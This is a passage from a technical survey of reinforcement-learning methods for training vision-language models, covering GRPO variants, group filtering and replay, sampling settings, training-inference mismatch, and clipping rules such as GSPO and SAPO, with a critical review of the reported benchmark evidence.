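Dropping the uninformative answers raised the average by only 0.8 points and lowered the MathVerse score. The small gain is unsurprising, since answers with zero advantage add nothing to the gradient anyway. Replay added another 1.7 points on average and improved scores on all five benchmarks. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of either gain is noise.

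Chris and colleagues use a similar buffer, and they also run the policy before training to build a pool of questions that already produce mixed groups. They report that this pool made early training over 10% more efficient. A pool chosen in advance goes out of date as the policy improves, so it can't replace selection during the run.

Other designs keep answers for much longer. Kulkarni and Fazli (2025), in *AVATAR*, trained models on video with sound using a buffer of 10,000 answers, with 40% reserved for the questions with the lowest recent rewards. Each stored answer may come from a much older policy, which makes the average reward of a replayed group an unreliable baseline. *AVATAR* instead uses the question's average reward over its last 20 new answers. If that average is 0.2, a stored correct answer has a positive advantage even when every other stored answer to the question is also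 correct.

They also divide each answer's current probability by its probability under the policy that generated it, but this ratio only partly corrects for the answer's age. If a correct answer has become 2.5 times as probable since it was stored, clipping stops it from contributing further. A wrong answer with the same ratio gets a penalty 2.5 times as large as a fresh one would, which can make updates erratic.

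On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, adding the buffer to GRPO raised the score on OmniBench, a test of reasoning over images and sound, from 45.4 to 47.8. It raised scores on five other benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The full method reached a training accuracy of 0.80 after 1,600 new answers, while GRPO had not reached it after 8,000. Kulkarni and Fazli describe this as 80% fewer generated answers. The full method also includes written hints and a different weighting of tokens, so the saving can't be attributed to replay alone. The 80% figure also excludes the computation spent on training with old answers.

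### Sampling extra questions and choosing among them

A program can avoid old answers altogether by generating more new ones. If a share $u$ of the groups in the last iteration was uninformative, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* multiplies the number of questions by

$$
\text{expansion ratio}=\frac{1}{1-u}.
$$

When 60% of groups are uninformative, the program has to sample an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 questions for each useful group. To get 512 useful groups, it samples about 1,280 questions and discards about 768. If 80% were uninformative, it would need about 2,560 questions.

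The program averages the ratio over recent iterations to keep it stable. Unlike DAPO, which keeps sampling until the batch is full, this method fixes the number of questions in advance, which makes it easier to divide the work evenly among many machines. But the estimate can lag. If the uninformative share rises from 60% to 70% in one iteration, 1,280 questions yield only 384 useful groups instead of 512.

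When a batch has more useful groups than it needs, the GLM program keeps those with the most even split between right and wrong answers, so a group with four correct answers out of eight takes priority over a group with one. Wang and colleagues' replay does nearly the opposite, since it favours the lone correct answer. Even splits give a steadier estimate, but preferring them can delay learning on hard questions that the policy has just begun to solve.

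The GLM developers also adjust which questions they sample, a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Sampling. Before training, they have several existing models attempt every question, and combine the results with human judgements to sort the questions into levels from very easy to very hard. During training, they record how often the policy succeeds at each level, and at every iteration they shift sampling away from questions that are too easy or too hard and towards those in between.

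This avoids generating groups that would only be discarded, but the policy trains less on questions it already answers reliably and on those it can't yet answer. Testing it occasionally on the easy questions would show whether it is getting worse at them. The GLM developers report faster improvement and better final results, but they don't publish a comparison with and without either method.

Graded rewards need a different test, because two boxes rarely have exactly the same overlap with the target. A program can compute the variance of each group's rewards and discard groups below a threshold. A group split evenly between overlaps of 0.95 and 0.96 has a variance of 0.000025, compared with 0.24 for the café group with two correct counts out of five. Discarding the first group stops GRPO from magnifying such a small difference.

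Filtering groups by reward variance isn't enough if the reward also includes a length penalty. If all eight answers are wrong and three are too long, the rewards differ, but the policy learns only to give shorter wrong answers. Requiring at least one positive reward removes such groups. The variance threshold also has to suit each task's reward scale, since a value chosen for 0/1 rewards could discard nearly every group in which the policy is learning to place boxes more precisely.

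### Mixing clear and noisy images

With images, a developer can also vary what the policy sees. In NoisyRollout, each group contains six answers to a question given with the original image and six given with a copy that has random noise added to its pixels. Suppose the policy always succeeds with the clear image and succeeds 60% of the time with the noisy one. Twelve answers given with the clear image would all be correct, but the combined group would contain both correct and wrong answers with probability $1-0.6^6=0.95$.

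The program then updates the policy as if it had generated all twelve answers from the clear image. If the noise made the policy read an 8 as a 3, the update makes that misreading less likely when the 8 is clear. Liu and colleagues argue that such contrasts improve perception, and that correct answers to noisy images give the policy examples of more robust reasoning.

The method creates a mismatch, because some of the sampled text would be very improbable given the clear image. Liu and colleagues found that a constant level of noise often made training unstable, so they gradually reduce it to almost zero by the end of the run. If a diagram is unreadable, a correct answer must have come from the question's text or a guess, and reinforcing it could strengthen the modality shortcuts that developers are trying to remove. Moderate noise and fill-in questions reduce this risk.

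Liu and colleagues compared the method with GRPO using the same total number of rollouts, 12 per question for the 7B model and 8 for the 32B one. These are averages over four visual mathematics benchmarks and HallusionBench:

| Model and training questions | GRPO | NoisyRollout |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Geometry3K | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| 7B, MMK12 (school mathematics) | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| 32B, Geometry3K | 64.7 | 65.5 |
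| 32B, MMK12 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

The noisy version scored higher in 19 of the 20 individual comparisons and tied in the other. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, although the gain at 32B is less than a point.

### Failures to see and failures to reason

When every answer to a question is wrong, more sampling may not help, so it is useful to find out why the policy fails. In *Stable-MM-R1*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the image with an accurate caption and ask again. If the policy now succeeds, they conclude that it had failed to read the image and add a visual hint, such as coordinates or the shapes present. If it still fails, they add the first step of the reasoning. A proprietary model, Seed-1.5-VL, writes the hints in advance. With these hints, the policy gave both right and wrong answers to about 30% of the questions it had always failed.

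The test can misclassify a reasoning failure as a visual one, because a caption that happens to state the key relation may leave the model with less to work out. The visual hints are also a questionable remedy, because they put into words what the policy should have learned to read from the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, captions in the training prompts greatly reduced what the models learned from the plots. A policy can earn reward on a hinted question without learning the missing skill, and nobody has measured whether that happens here.

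The second half of the method changes which answers make up each group. It measures the policy's confidence in an answer by the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over its tokens, where a lower value means higher confidence. Eight of the 16 answers in a group are selected by correctness and confidence: four correct with low confidence, two correct with high confidence and two wrong with high confidence. The other eight are sampled at random, after the program discards wrong answers with low confidence. All 16 come from the current step.

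This selection changes the advantages, because six of the eight selected answers are correct whatever the policy's true success rate. Suppose that rate is 25% and the random half reflects it, with two correct answers out of eight. The whole group then has eight correct answers out of 16 and advantages of +1 and −1, instead of the +1.73 and −0.58 of an ordinary group. The selection therefore penalizes mistakes more and reinforces rare successes less. Ye and colleagues accept this shift as a trade-off. When the policy has produced no correct answer, the program falls back on ordinary sampling.

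In Ye and colleagues' comparison on a 7B model, GRPO averaged 60.7 over three benchmarks and DAPO averaged 62.0. Hints alone raised GRPO's score to 63.8, selection alone raised it to 64.7, and both together raised it to 65.8. GRPO and DAPO often deteriorated after step 250, so the comparison uses each method's best score from before the decline. The selection result is more useful to other developers because selection doesn't require a stronger model to write hints.

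Their larger claim, a 9.7-point lead over other open 7B models, is less well supported. They say all the open models' scores come from a majority vote over eight answers, which usually beats a single answer. But their VL-Rethinker scores on MathVista, MathVision, MMMU and MMMU-Pro are identical to the single-answer scores that Wang and colleagues published.

### Screening descriptions before reasoning

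If a rollout begins by describing the image, a program can check the description before paying for the reasoning that follows. *MIRL* does this in three steps:

1. The policy writes ten short descriptions of the image.
2. The program scores each one by how much more probable its words are with the image than without it, and keeps the best six.
3. The policy writes two complete answers from each of the six, which gives a group of twelve.

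If a word has a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.3 without it, it contributes $\log(0.6/0.3)=0.69$ to the average. "Angle BAC is 35 degrees" scores high, while "there are some angles and lines" scores low. The score measures dependence on the image, not truth, so a confident misreading of 35 as 85 could also score high. Across six benchmarks, answers in higher score bands were more often correct, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 between a band's score and its accuracy. Because these correlations compare bands, they are weak evidence of how well the score predicts whether a single answer is correct.

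Twelve complete answers are 25% fewer than the sixteen in the main comparison, but the saving in computation is less certain. A description makes up about 15% of an answer, so ten descriptions take as much computation as 1.5 answers, and scoring them takes as much as another 0.3. The published estimate adds these to twelve full answers, for a total of 13.8 and a saving of 14%. If the policy continues from the stored descriptions instead of rewriting them, the twelve answers need only 12 × 0.85 = 10.2, which lowers the total to 12 and raises the saving to 25%. Both savings are estimates, not measured running times.

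The program also rewards each description for its score. Tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B show that this reward matters as much as the screening:

| Training method | Complete answers per question | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 12 | 69.17 |
| DAPO | 16 | 69.76 |
| Screening and description reward | 12 | 70.22 |
| Random choice of descriptions, with reward | 12 | 68.74 |
| Screening, without description reward | 12 | 68.37 |

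Neither part alone did better than twelve ordinary DAPO answers. The formula for mixed groups suggests why. Suppose the policy describes an easy image correctly 70% of the time and then reasons correctly 90% of the time. Without screening, its success rate is 63% and a group of twelve is almost certain to be mixed. If screening leaves only correct descriptions, the success rate rises to 90% and the chance of a mixed group drops to 72%. Screening removes the failures that could have been used to train the policy to see better, so the descriptions need their own reward.

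On hard questions, screening instead makes a group more likely to include both right and wrong answers. If the policy describes the image correctly 30% of the time and then reasons correctly 20% of the time, twelve ordinary answers are mixed in this way with probability 0.52. If three of the six descriptions left after screening are correct, the probability is 0.74. Screening only the questions that the policy usually fails might therefore work better, but this is untested. The method's advantage over sixteen DAPO answers is less than half a point on one model, so for now the reason to use it is that it takes less compute.

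### Temperature and top-p

The simplest way to make answers differ is to raise the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and only the first leads to the right answer. At $T=2$ the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and at $T=0.5$ they become 0.988 and 0.012. The chance that eight rollouts include both right and wrong answers is 0.57 at $T=1$, 0.90 at $T=2$ and 0.09 at $T=0.5$. At a temperature of zero, the policy always picks the most probable token, so all the rollouts are the same.

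In a real answer, however, a higher temperature makes every token more random, including those that have nothing to do with the image. Liu and colleagues argue that this often produces superficial variety, such as different wording around the same misread label. A higher temperature can also cause random errors on questions the policy could otherwise answer correctly, and the resulting mix of right and wrong answers provides little useful training signal. Liu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and *MIRL* all sample at a temperature of 1, where the policy samples from the same probabilities that the optimiser then adjusts, apart from any mismatch between the training and inference software.

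Top-p sampling limits the randomness by excluding improbable tokens. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, so a top-p of 1 excludes nothing. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the first three.

Some earlier work recommends top-p values around 0.9 for stable rollouts, but the GLM developers got rid of the garbled text in their later iterations by setting top-p to 1. They suggest that excluding rare tokens leaves them undertrained. Training can't penalize a token for appearing in the wrong place if the policy never samples it, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other tokens.

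Full sampling has a small drawback. If very unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, a 1,000-token answer will contain one on average. That is tolerable if the policy can recover from it, and GRPO can use the resulting failures to make such tokens rarer. The GLM developers give no figures for their finding, but a developer whose model starts producing garbled text can test it by changing a single setting.

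## Setting the starting checkpoint and the update rule

Training can fail even when every group in a batch is useful, if the policy starts from a poor checkpoint or the updates push it in the wrong direction. Developers address the first risk with a cold start (supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning) and the second with clipping, penalties and filters. Most of these methods come from text-only training, so their results there help test the claim that images make training less stable.

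### What the cold start teaches

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* uses the cold start to teach a style of reasoning and answering, not new knowledge. The examples are long worked solutions in the tagged layout that the verifier requires. The developers strongly recommend that the policy learn this layout completely before reinforcement learning begins because, in their experience, mixing a format reward with a correctness reward can destabilise training if format errors are still frequent.

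The reason may lie in how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose a well-formed answer earns 0.2 and a correct answer that the verifier can parse earns another 1. In a group of eight, four rollouts have the right layout but a wrong answer, and the other four have a broken layout. GRPO normalizes their rewards of 0.2 and 0 to advantages of +1 and −1, so the update reinforces layout as strongly as it would reinforce correct answers if half the group had solved the problem. If one of the malformed rollouts contained the correct answer, the update also makes that answer less likely.

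The developers found that reinforcement learning still succeeded when the worked solutions contained inconsistent formatting or repetitive patterns, although clean examples led to steadier training and better final results. When the solutions contained a lot of meaningless reasoning, training became severely unstable and sometimes collapsed. The kind of noise may explain the difference. A policy can unlearn a stray tag because rollouts with the tag lose reward. But if its reasoning has no bearing on its answers, correct answers come by luck, and GRPO reinforces the meaningless reasoning that preceded them. The developers filter out wrong tags, mixed languages and redundant reasoning, and they add good answers from earlier reinforcement learning runs to the next cold start.

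Doubling the cold start from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raised the average score by about two points, but after reinforcement learning the two models performed almost equally well. The score after the cold start is therefore a poor guide to which checkpoint to use, though this was one experiment and it varied only the length of the cold start. The content of the cold start still matters, because clean examples give better final results. A short reinforcement learning run from each candidate checkpoint would be a more direct way to choose.

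### How far the policy may drift

The GLM developers report that KL divergence rises faster in vision-language models, but they give no matched text-only run for comparison. The images could cause the faster rise, but so could different questions, longer answers or a starting checkpoint that had more to learn.

The GLM developers dropped their KL penalty after finding that it held the model back. Suppose, for example, that a policy learns to begin geometry problems by listing the labels in the diagram, and the probability of the first token in that list rises from 0.01 to 0.5. With the estimate from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty on this token is $0.02-\log 0.02-1=2.93$ times $\beta$, which is 0.12 at $\beta=0.04$ and 0.003 at $\beta=0.001$. Even 0.12 looks small beside an advantage of 1, but advantages vanish once every rollout in a group succeeds, while the penalty keeps pulling the policy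 back towards its earlier behaviour. The GLM result is therefore more reason to be wary of a strong penalty than of a very weak one.

*Youtu-VL* also drops the penalty and reports faster convergence and steadier training, but it changed the numerical format of the computation at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to either change alone. Without the penalty, groups with identical rewards contribute nothing to the update, so the number of rollouts that shape each update can vary widely. The GLM developers regard this variation as a cause of instability.

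Without a KL penalty, clipping is the main limit on each update. The usual symmetric limits restrain rare tokens more than common ones. With $\epsilon=0.2$, clipping stops rewarding increases above 0.012 for a token that starts at probability 0.01, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which is higher than any probability can be. Common tokens can therefore become dominant in a few updates while rare alternatives grow slowly. The GLM developers found that raising the upper limit helped prevent entropy collapse. Youtu-VL sets $\epsilon$ to 0.20 for the lower limit and 0.24 for the upper.

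Methods also differ in how they average the loss over tokens. GRPO averages within each rollout first, so every rollout has equal weight. DAPO averages over all tokens in the batch, so a rollout of 4,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 400. The GLM developers saw no significant difference in average reward between the two, but averaging within each rollout was more stable, possibly because it limits the influence of a long, garbled answer.

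### Premature certainty and runaway randomness

Entropy falls too far when training keeps reinforcing answers the policy already gives most often. Suppose the policy almost always counts the red chairs in the café by scanning from left to right, and this usually works. Each update makes this method more likely, until no rollout uses another. If the method fails on a crowded photograph, every rollout fails in the same way and GRPO has no better answer to reinforce.

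Entropy rises too far when updates make unlikely tokens more probable. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy of that choice is 0.056. At 0.90 and 0.10 it is 0.325, nearly six times as high. A small increase helps the model explore, but in a long answer a few badly chosen tokens can spoil everything that follows. GLM's bonus for high entropy, which failed, deliberately encouraged this increase.

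Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that handles text, images, video and audio. The report uses "entropy collapse" to mean a sharp early rise or fall in entropy, and links it to modality bias, in which the policy gradually loses the ability to combine information from several modalities. This could happen if one modality earns reward sooner than another. For example, a policy that quickly becomes certain of an answer from the question's wording stops producing the rollouts that would have shown the value of looking at the image.

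The link is still a hypothesis, because the published training curves compare update rules and don't measure how much the policy relies on each modality. The report also names two causes of entropy collapse, neither of which requires an image. The first is overfitting to easy questions early in training, and the second is a numerical mismatch between the program that generates the rollouts and the one that updates the policy.

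### When two programs disagree about a probability

Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same parameters, but they can give different probabilities to the same token, which is called training-inference mismatch. It arises because computers round numbers as they calculate, so programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get different results. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

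*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. After the words "The problem states", the rollout program continued with "that", but the training program gave the highest probability, 0.56, to a colon and a line break. Such reversals are rare. In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the average gap between the two programs' log-probabilities was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

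Small errors also add up over a long answer. Suppose the two log-probabilities differ by 0.001 for every token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log errors add. The result depends on whether they all point in the same direction or vary at random:

| Answer length | Factor if all errors point the same way | Typical factor if errors are random |
|---|---|---|
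| 100 tokens | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 tokens | 22,026 | 1.11 |

GRPO weights each token separately, so these factors never appear in its objective. They still matter because they show how much the two programs would differ in the probability they assign to the whole answer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single-token correction adjusts only for the choice of that token, not for the probability of reaching that point in the text.

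The zero-mismatch study tested whether mismatch alone can ruin a run. It introduced VeXact, a rollout program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used rollout program, on text-only mathematics. The first test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, and a simple algorithm with one update per batch. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME 2024 score reached 0.534.

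The team then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. KL divergence between the old and updated policies hardly changed during the first 700 steps of the vLLM run, so a flat KL curve doesn't show that training is stable.

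That vLLM run used a common method in which the training program recalculates the old probabilities. The ratio in GRPO then starts at 1 even if the rollout program had given the token a very different probability, so the mismatch doesn't trigger clipping. Using the rollout program's probabilities instead avoids this, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The optimiser was improving the policy as the training program computed it, but some of the improvement didn't carry over to the rollout program. In a separate check over ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

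*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the disagreement at its source. Developers can use routines whose results don't depend on batch size, compute the output layer with 32-bit numbers, or replace the common 16-bit format, BF16, with FP16. Near 1, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, compared with 0.008 for BF16, so rounding errors are smaller. Youtu-VL trains in FP16. VeXact achieves exact agreement, but it is slower because it can't use some of the optimisations that make rollout programs fast.

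Images could plausibly add to the mismatch. Both programs have to resize the image, cut it into patches and run the encoder. If they resized a receipt slightly differently, every visual token would change, and so could the probability of every word in the answer. The VeXact experiments can't test this because they use only text. The reports on ERNIE 5.0 and *LongCat-Next* (2026), another multimodal model, attribute the mismatch to numerical differences but don't specifically identify image processing as a cause.

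To measure how much of the gap comes from the encoder, a developer could have the two programs score the same saved answers twice, first with each program processing the image itself, and then with both receiving identical visual vectors. Any reduction in the gap would come from image processing. If the encoder is frozen, sharing the vectors could also reduce the gap during training, because each image's vectors stay the same throughout the run.

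### A feedback loop in LongCat-Next

LongCat-Next, from the Chinese company Meituan, represents images, sound and text as tokens from fixed vocabularies. During reinforcement learning on image questions, its entropy and its training-inference mismatch rose together until the rollouts contained garbled text. The developers describe a feedback loop:

1. The rollout program writes a token that it considers likely, with a probability above 0.4, while the training program gives it only about 0.01. For the other tokens in the answer, the average gap is around 0.001.
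2. The policy continues from this stray token, so the rest of the answer becomes unreliable.
3. The answer enters the training batch. If it has a positive advantage, the update makes the stray token and the text after it more likely.
4. The policy now gives more probability to unsuitable tokens, which raises its entropy.
5. The next rollouts contain more such tokens, and the loop repeats. The gradients surge and the reward falls.

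The third step is especially harmful because GRPO updates improbable tokens most strongly. The update to a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.10 for one with probability 0.90, so GRPO raises the logit of a stray token with a positive advantage about ten times as strongly as that of a well-established one.

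The developers first tried truncated importance sampling, which multiplies a token's contribution by the ratio of its training probability to its rollout probability, up to a cap. This delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps, probably because the model still learned from the garbled text after the stray token. The stray token itself gets a weight of 0.01/0.4 = 0.025 and almost disappears from the update, but the tokens after it keep nearly their full weight because both programs assign them similar probabilities once the stray token is in place.

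Averaging over the answer can hide a single token with an extreme ratio. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 0.025 and the others have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is $0.025^{1/1000}\approx 0.996$. A filter that allowed a 1% deviation would keep the answer.

*LongCat-Next* therefore discards a whole answer if its entropy is more than a set number of standard deviations above the batch average, or if the two probabilities for any single token differ by more than a fixed amount. The second test would catch the stray token above, but it also discards long answers more often. If one token in 10,000 exceeded the limit, the test would discard about 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers. A developer using it should check that it isn't biasing the policy toward short answers.

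In LongCat-Next, entropy, mismatch and gradient size rise together, which doesn't prove that mismatch came first. The VeXact experiments make it more credible that mismatch causes the instability, because removing it was enough to keep training stable. Corrections that leave the rollout program unchanged may also work, since a combination of existing ones closely matched the zero-mismatch run.

### One ratio for the whole answer

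In mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE 5.0, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. ERNIE 5.0 uses less than 3% of its parameters at a time. A tiny numerical difference can make the router pick a different expert, which can abruptly change a token's probability.

Updates can also change which experts a model activates. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that after each update of a text-only 30-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer had changed. The token ratios in GRPO then fluctuated so much that training failed to converge properly. The team's earlier remedy, routing replay, stored the original choice of experts and reused it when computing the ratios, which required extra memory and communication.

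Their newer method, GSPO, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$
s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q,I)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q,I)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.
$$

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so random rises and falls largely cancel, and every token in an answer gets the same weight. Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does. The clipping limits have to be much tighter than in GRPO. They used 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for their GRPO baseline. For a 1,000-token answer, the upper limit still allows the probability of the whole answer to rise by a factor of $1.0004^{1000}=1.49$.

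GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates as GRPO did, yet it learned faster and stayed stable without routing replay. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level updates are noisy. They also expect GSPO to tolerate mismatch better, because small errors matter less when averaged over an answer. But the same averaging can hide a single stray token, as in the LongCat-Next example.

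The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* describes what happened when its developers combined GSPO with a mismatch filter. For a ratio $k$ of training to rollout probability, the filter applies the weight

$$
M(k)=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } \alpha\le k\le\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

When they computed $k$ for whole answers, the filter removed many low-entropy answers and entropy collapsed early in training. They then computed $k$ for each token but kept GSPO's whole-answer ratio for the policy update, and training was stable. A whole-answer ratio can therefore limit how far the policy moves while a token-level filter removes numerical faults.

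Their second rule protects the policy from overtraining on easy questions. If the success rate on a question is above one threshold and a correct answer's entropy is below another, the rule reduces or removes that answer's contribution to the update. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of +0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87, so the positive and negative advantages balance. Removing all the correct answers would leave only the penalty for the wrong one. That would stop the update from further raising the probability of the policy's most likely answer, but an update made up mostly of penalties is also risky.

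### Softer clipping

*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why penalising a token is risky. The penalty raises the scores of all the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Only a few of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are suitable at any point, so some of the probability goes to unsuitable ones. Rewarding a token lowers the scores of the alternatives.

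Their method, SAPO, replaces the hard clipping limit with a weight that declines smoothly as the token ratio $r$ moves away from 1:

$$
w(r)=\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2}(r-1)\right).
$$

The function sech² equals 1 at zero and falls towards zero on either side, and a larger $\tau$ makes it fall faster. Gao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.0 for tokens with positive advantages and 1.05 for the others. For a token with a positive advantage, the weights compare as follows:

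| Token ratio | GRPO with an upper limit of 1.2 | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.07 |

SAPO is far more permissive than GRPO in the middle rows, but stricter when a token in a below-average answer has become more likely since sampling. GRPO doesn't clip such a token, so the penalty grows with the ratio and is five times the normal size at a ratio of 5. Under SAPO, the penalty at that ratio is about 0.3 times the normal size. This difference may matter more for stability than the softness of SAPO's limit.

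Gao and colleagues tested SAPO on text-only mathematics with a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. GSPO and GRPO with routing replay both collapsed early, while SAPO remained stable and scored higher. The same research group had earlier reported stable GSPO training throughout, using the same base model and the same number of updates per batch, so GSPO's stability evidently depends on other details of the run. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods, including SAPO, may eventually become unstable.

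Training was least stable with the second $\tau$ lowered to 0.95 and most stable with it at 1.05, but these settings barely change the weights. At a ratio of 1.2, the weight is 0.990 with a $\tau$ of 1.0 and 0.989 with 1.05, and most ratios in the data were even closer to 1. The difference in stability could come from rare tokens with extreme ratios or from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would help to determine which.

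They also compared the three methods on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model, using a mix of text and image tasks. SAPO improved steadily and beat both alternatives with the same amount of computation. However, only one of the four benchmarks, MathVision, requires images. The others are text-only tests of competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The comparison supports SAPO for mixed training of a mixture-of-experts model, but it provides little evidence that SAPO solves a problem specific to images.

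### Images or experts?

Several of the large multimodal models whose developers report instability are also mixture-of-experts models, which makes it easy to blame the images for a problem caused by the experts. Comparing the runs side by side helps to separate the two:

| Run | Architecture | Training questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO with vLLM | Ordinary (dense) | Text | Reward fell to nearly zero |
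| Qwen3-30B-A3B, simple algorithm with vLLM | Mixture of experts | Text | Reward fell by more than half |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO and GRPO in the SAPO study | Mixture of experts | Text | Early collapse |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, SAPO | Mixture of experts | Text and images | Steady gains |
| ERNIE 5.0, whole-answer filter | Mixture of experts | Several modalities | Early entropy collapse |
| LongCat-Next, before filtering | Not stated | Images | Rising entropy, garbled text |

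The first row shows that a run can collapse without images or experts. There is direct evidence that experts add to the instability, since about a tenth of them changed after each update. Gao and colleagues also found that token ratios varied more within an answer in a 30B mixture-of-experts model than in a dense 4B one. Both measurements come from text-only models, so a vision-language model with experts would have this extra noise even if images added none.

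It is unclear whether the mixture-of-experts design caused LongCat-Next's garbled text. The full model is a mixture of experts with 68.5 billion parameters, but its developers also ran reinforcement learning with a dense 7-billion-parameter language model in its place, and they don't say which version produced the garbled text. If it was the dense one, the mixture-of-experts design can't be the cause, and the images or their unusual encoding become more likely causes.

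The fourth row is evidence that images don't make training inherently unstable. *Youtu-VL* also mixes text-only and image questions in its reasoning stage and reports stable training, and ERNIE 5.0's training became stable after a change to its update rule, with the same mixture of modalities. These recipes show that any difficulty images add is manageable, at least with the methods that text-only training also needs, though developers may have worked harder to reach the same stability.

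A direct test would train the same model on the same problems twice, once as text and once as images. GLM's observation about KL divergence doesn't come from such a test, and the ERNIE 5.0 and LongCat-Next curves compare update rules, not input types. *Same Reward, Different Skills* comes closest by comparing diagrams with captions, but it measured accuracy, not KL divergence, entropy or mismatch. The captions also left out some of what the diagrams showed, so the two versions weren't equivalent.

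Synthetic tasks would make a fair comparison easier. A program can write out every coordinate in a plot, or every connection in a graph, so the text contains the same facts as the picture. The two versions should also start with similar success rates. With eight rollouts per problem and equally difficult problems within each version, a model with a success rate of 50% on text and 10% on images would produce both right and wrong answers in 99% of the text groups but only 57% of the image groups. The image run could then look less stable because fewer rollouts contributed to each update. Adjusting the difficulty to equalise the success rates, and repeating both runs with several seeds on a dense model, would separate the effect of the images from these other causes.

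## Training the model to depend on the image

A policy can still misread images after a stable training run. GRPO rewards the final answer and has no term for how much that answer depends on the image. Wang and colleagues attributed 67% of 200 errors by a GRPO-trained 3B model to misreading. Their method, Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), adds a term for this dependence. Other teams keep the reward unchanged and change which tokens it reinforces.

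Misreading images also accounts for most of the errors that current frontier models make on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, with six attempts per question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so this is a large share of a small number of errors. The 73% also depends partly on how the questions were selected, because the team kept only those that at least one earlier model got wrong. The share is lower on harder material. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models to perception, 41% to inferring what the image leaves out, such as a hidden quantity, and 5% to abstract reasoning.

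Developers can choose questions that require the image, as described earlier. The methods below keep the same questions but change the training update. The next section covers MAPO, an audio counterpart.

### Paying for divergence

PAPO starts with an ordinary GRPO step and adds three more:

1. The policy writes a group of answers with the real image, and the verifier rewards them as usual.
2. The program blacks out a random 60% of the image's patches.
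3. The policy computes the probability of every token in the same answers again, this time with the masked image. It writes no new text.
4. The optimiser adds a bonus for the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The full objective is

$$
\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]-\eta_1 H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}],
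$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy given the real image and $\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}$ is the same policy given the masked one. The weight $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The last two terms penalise high entropy, with weights $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and the optimiser averages all the added terms over tokens.

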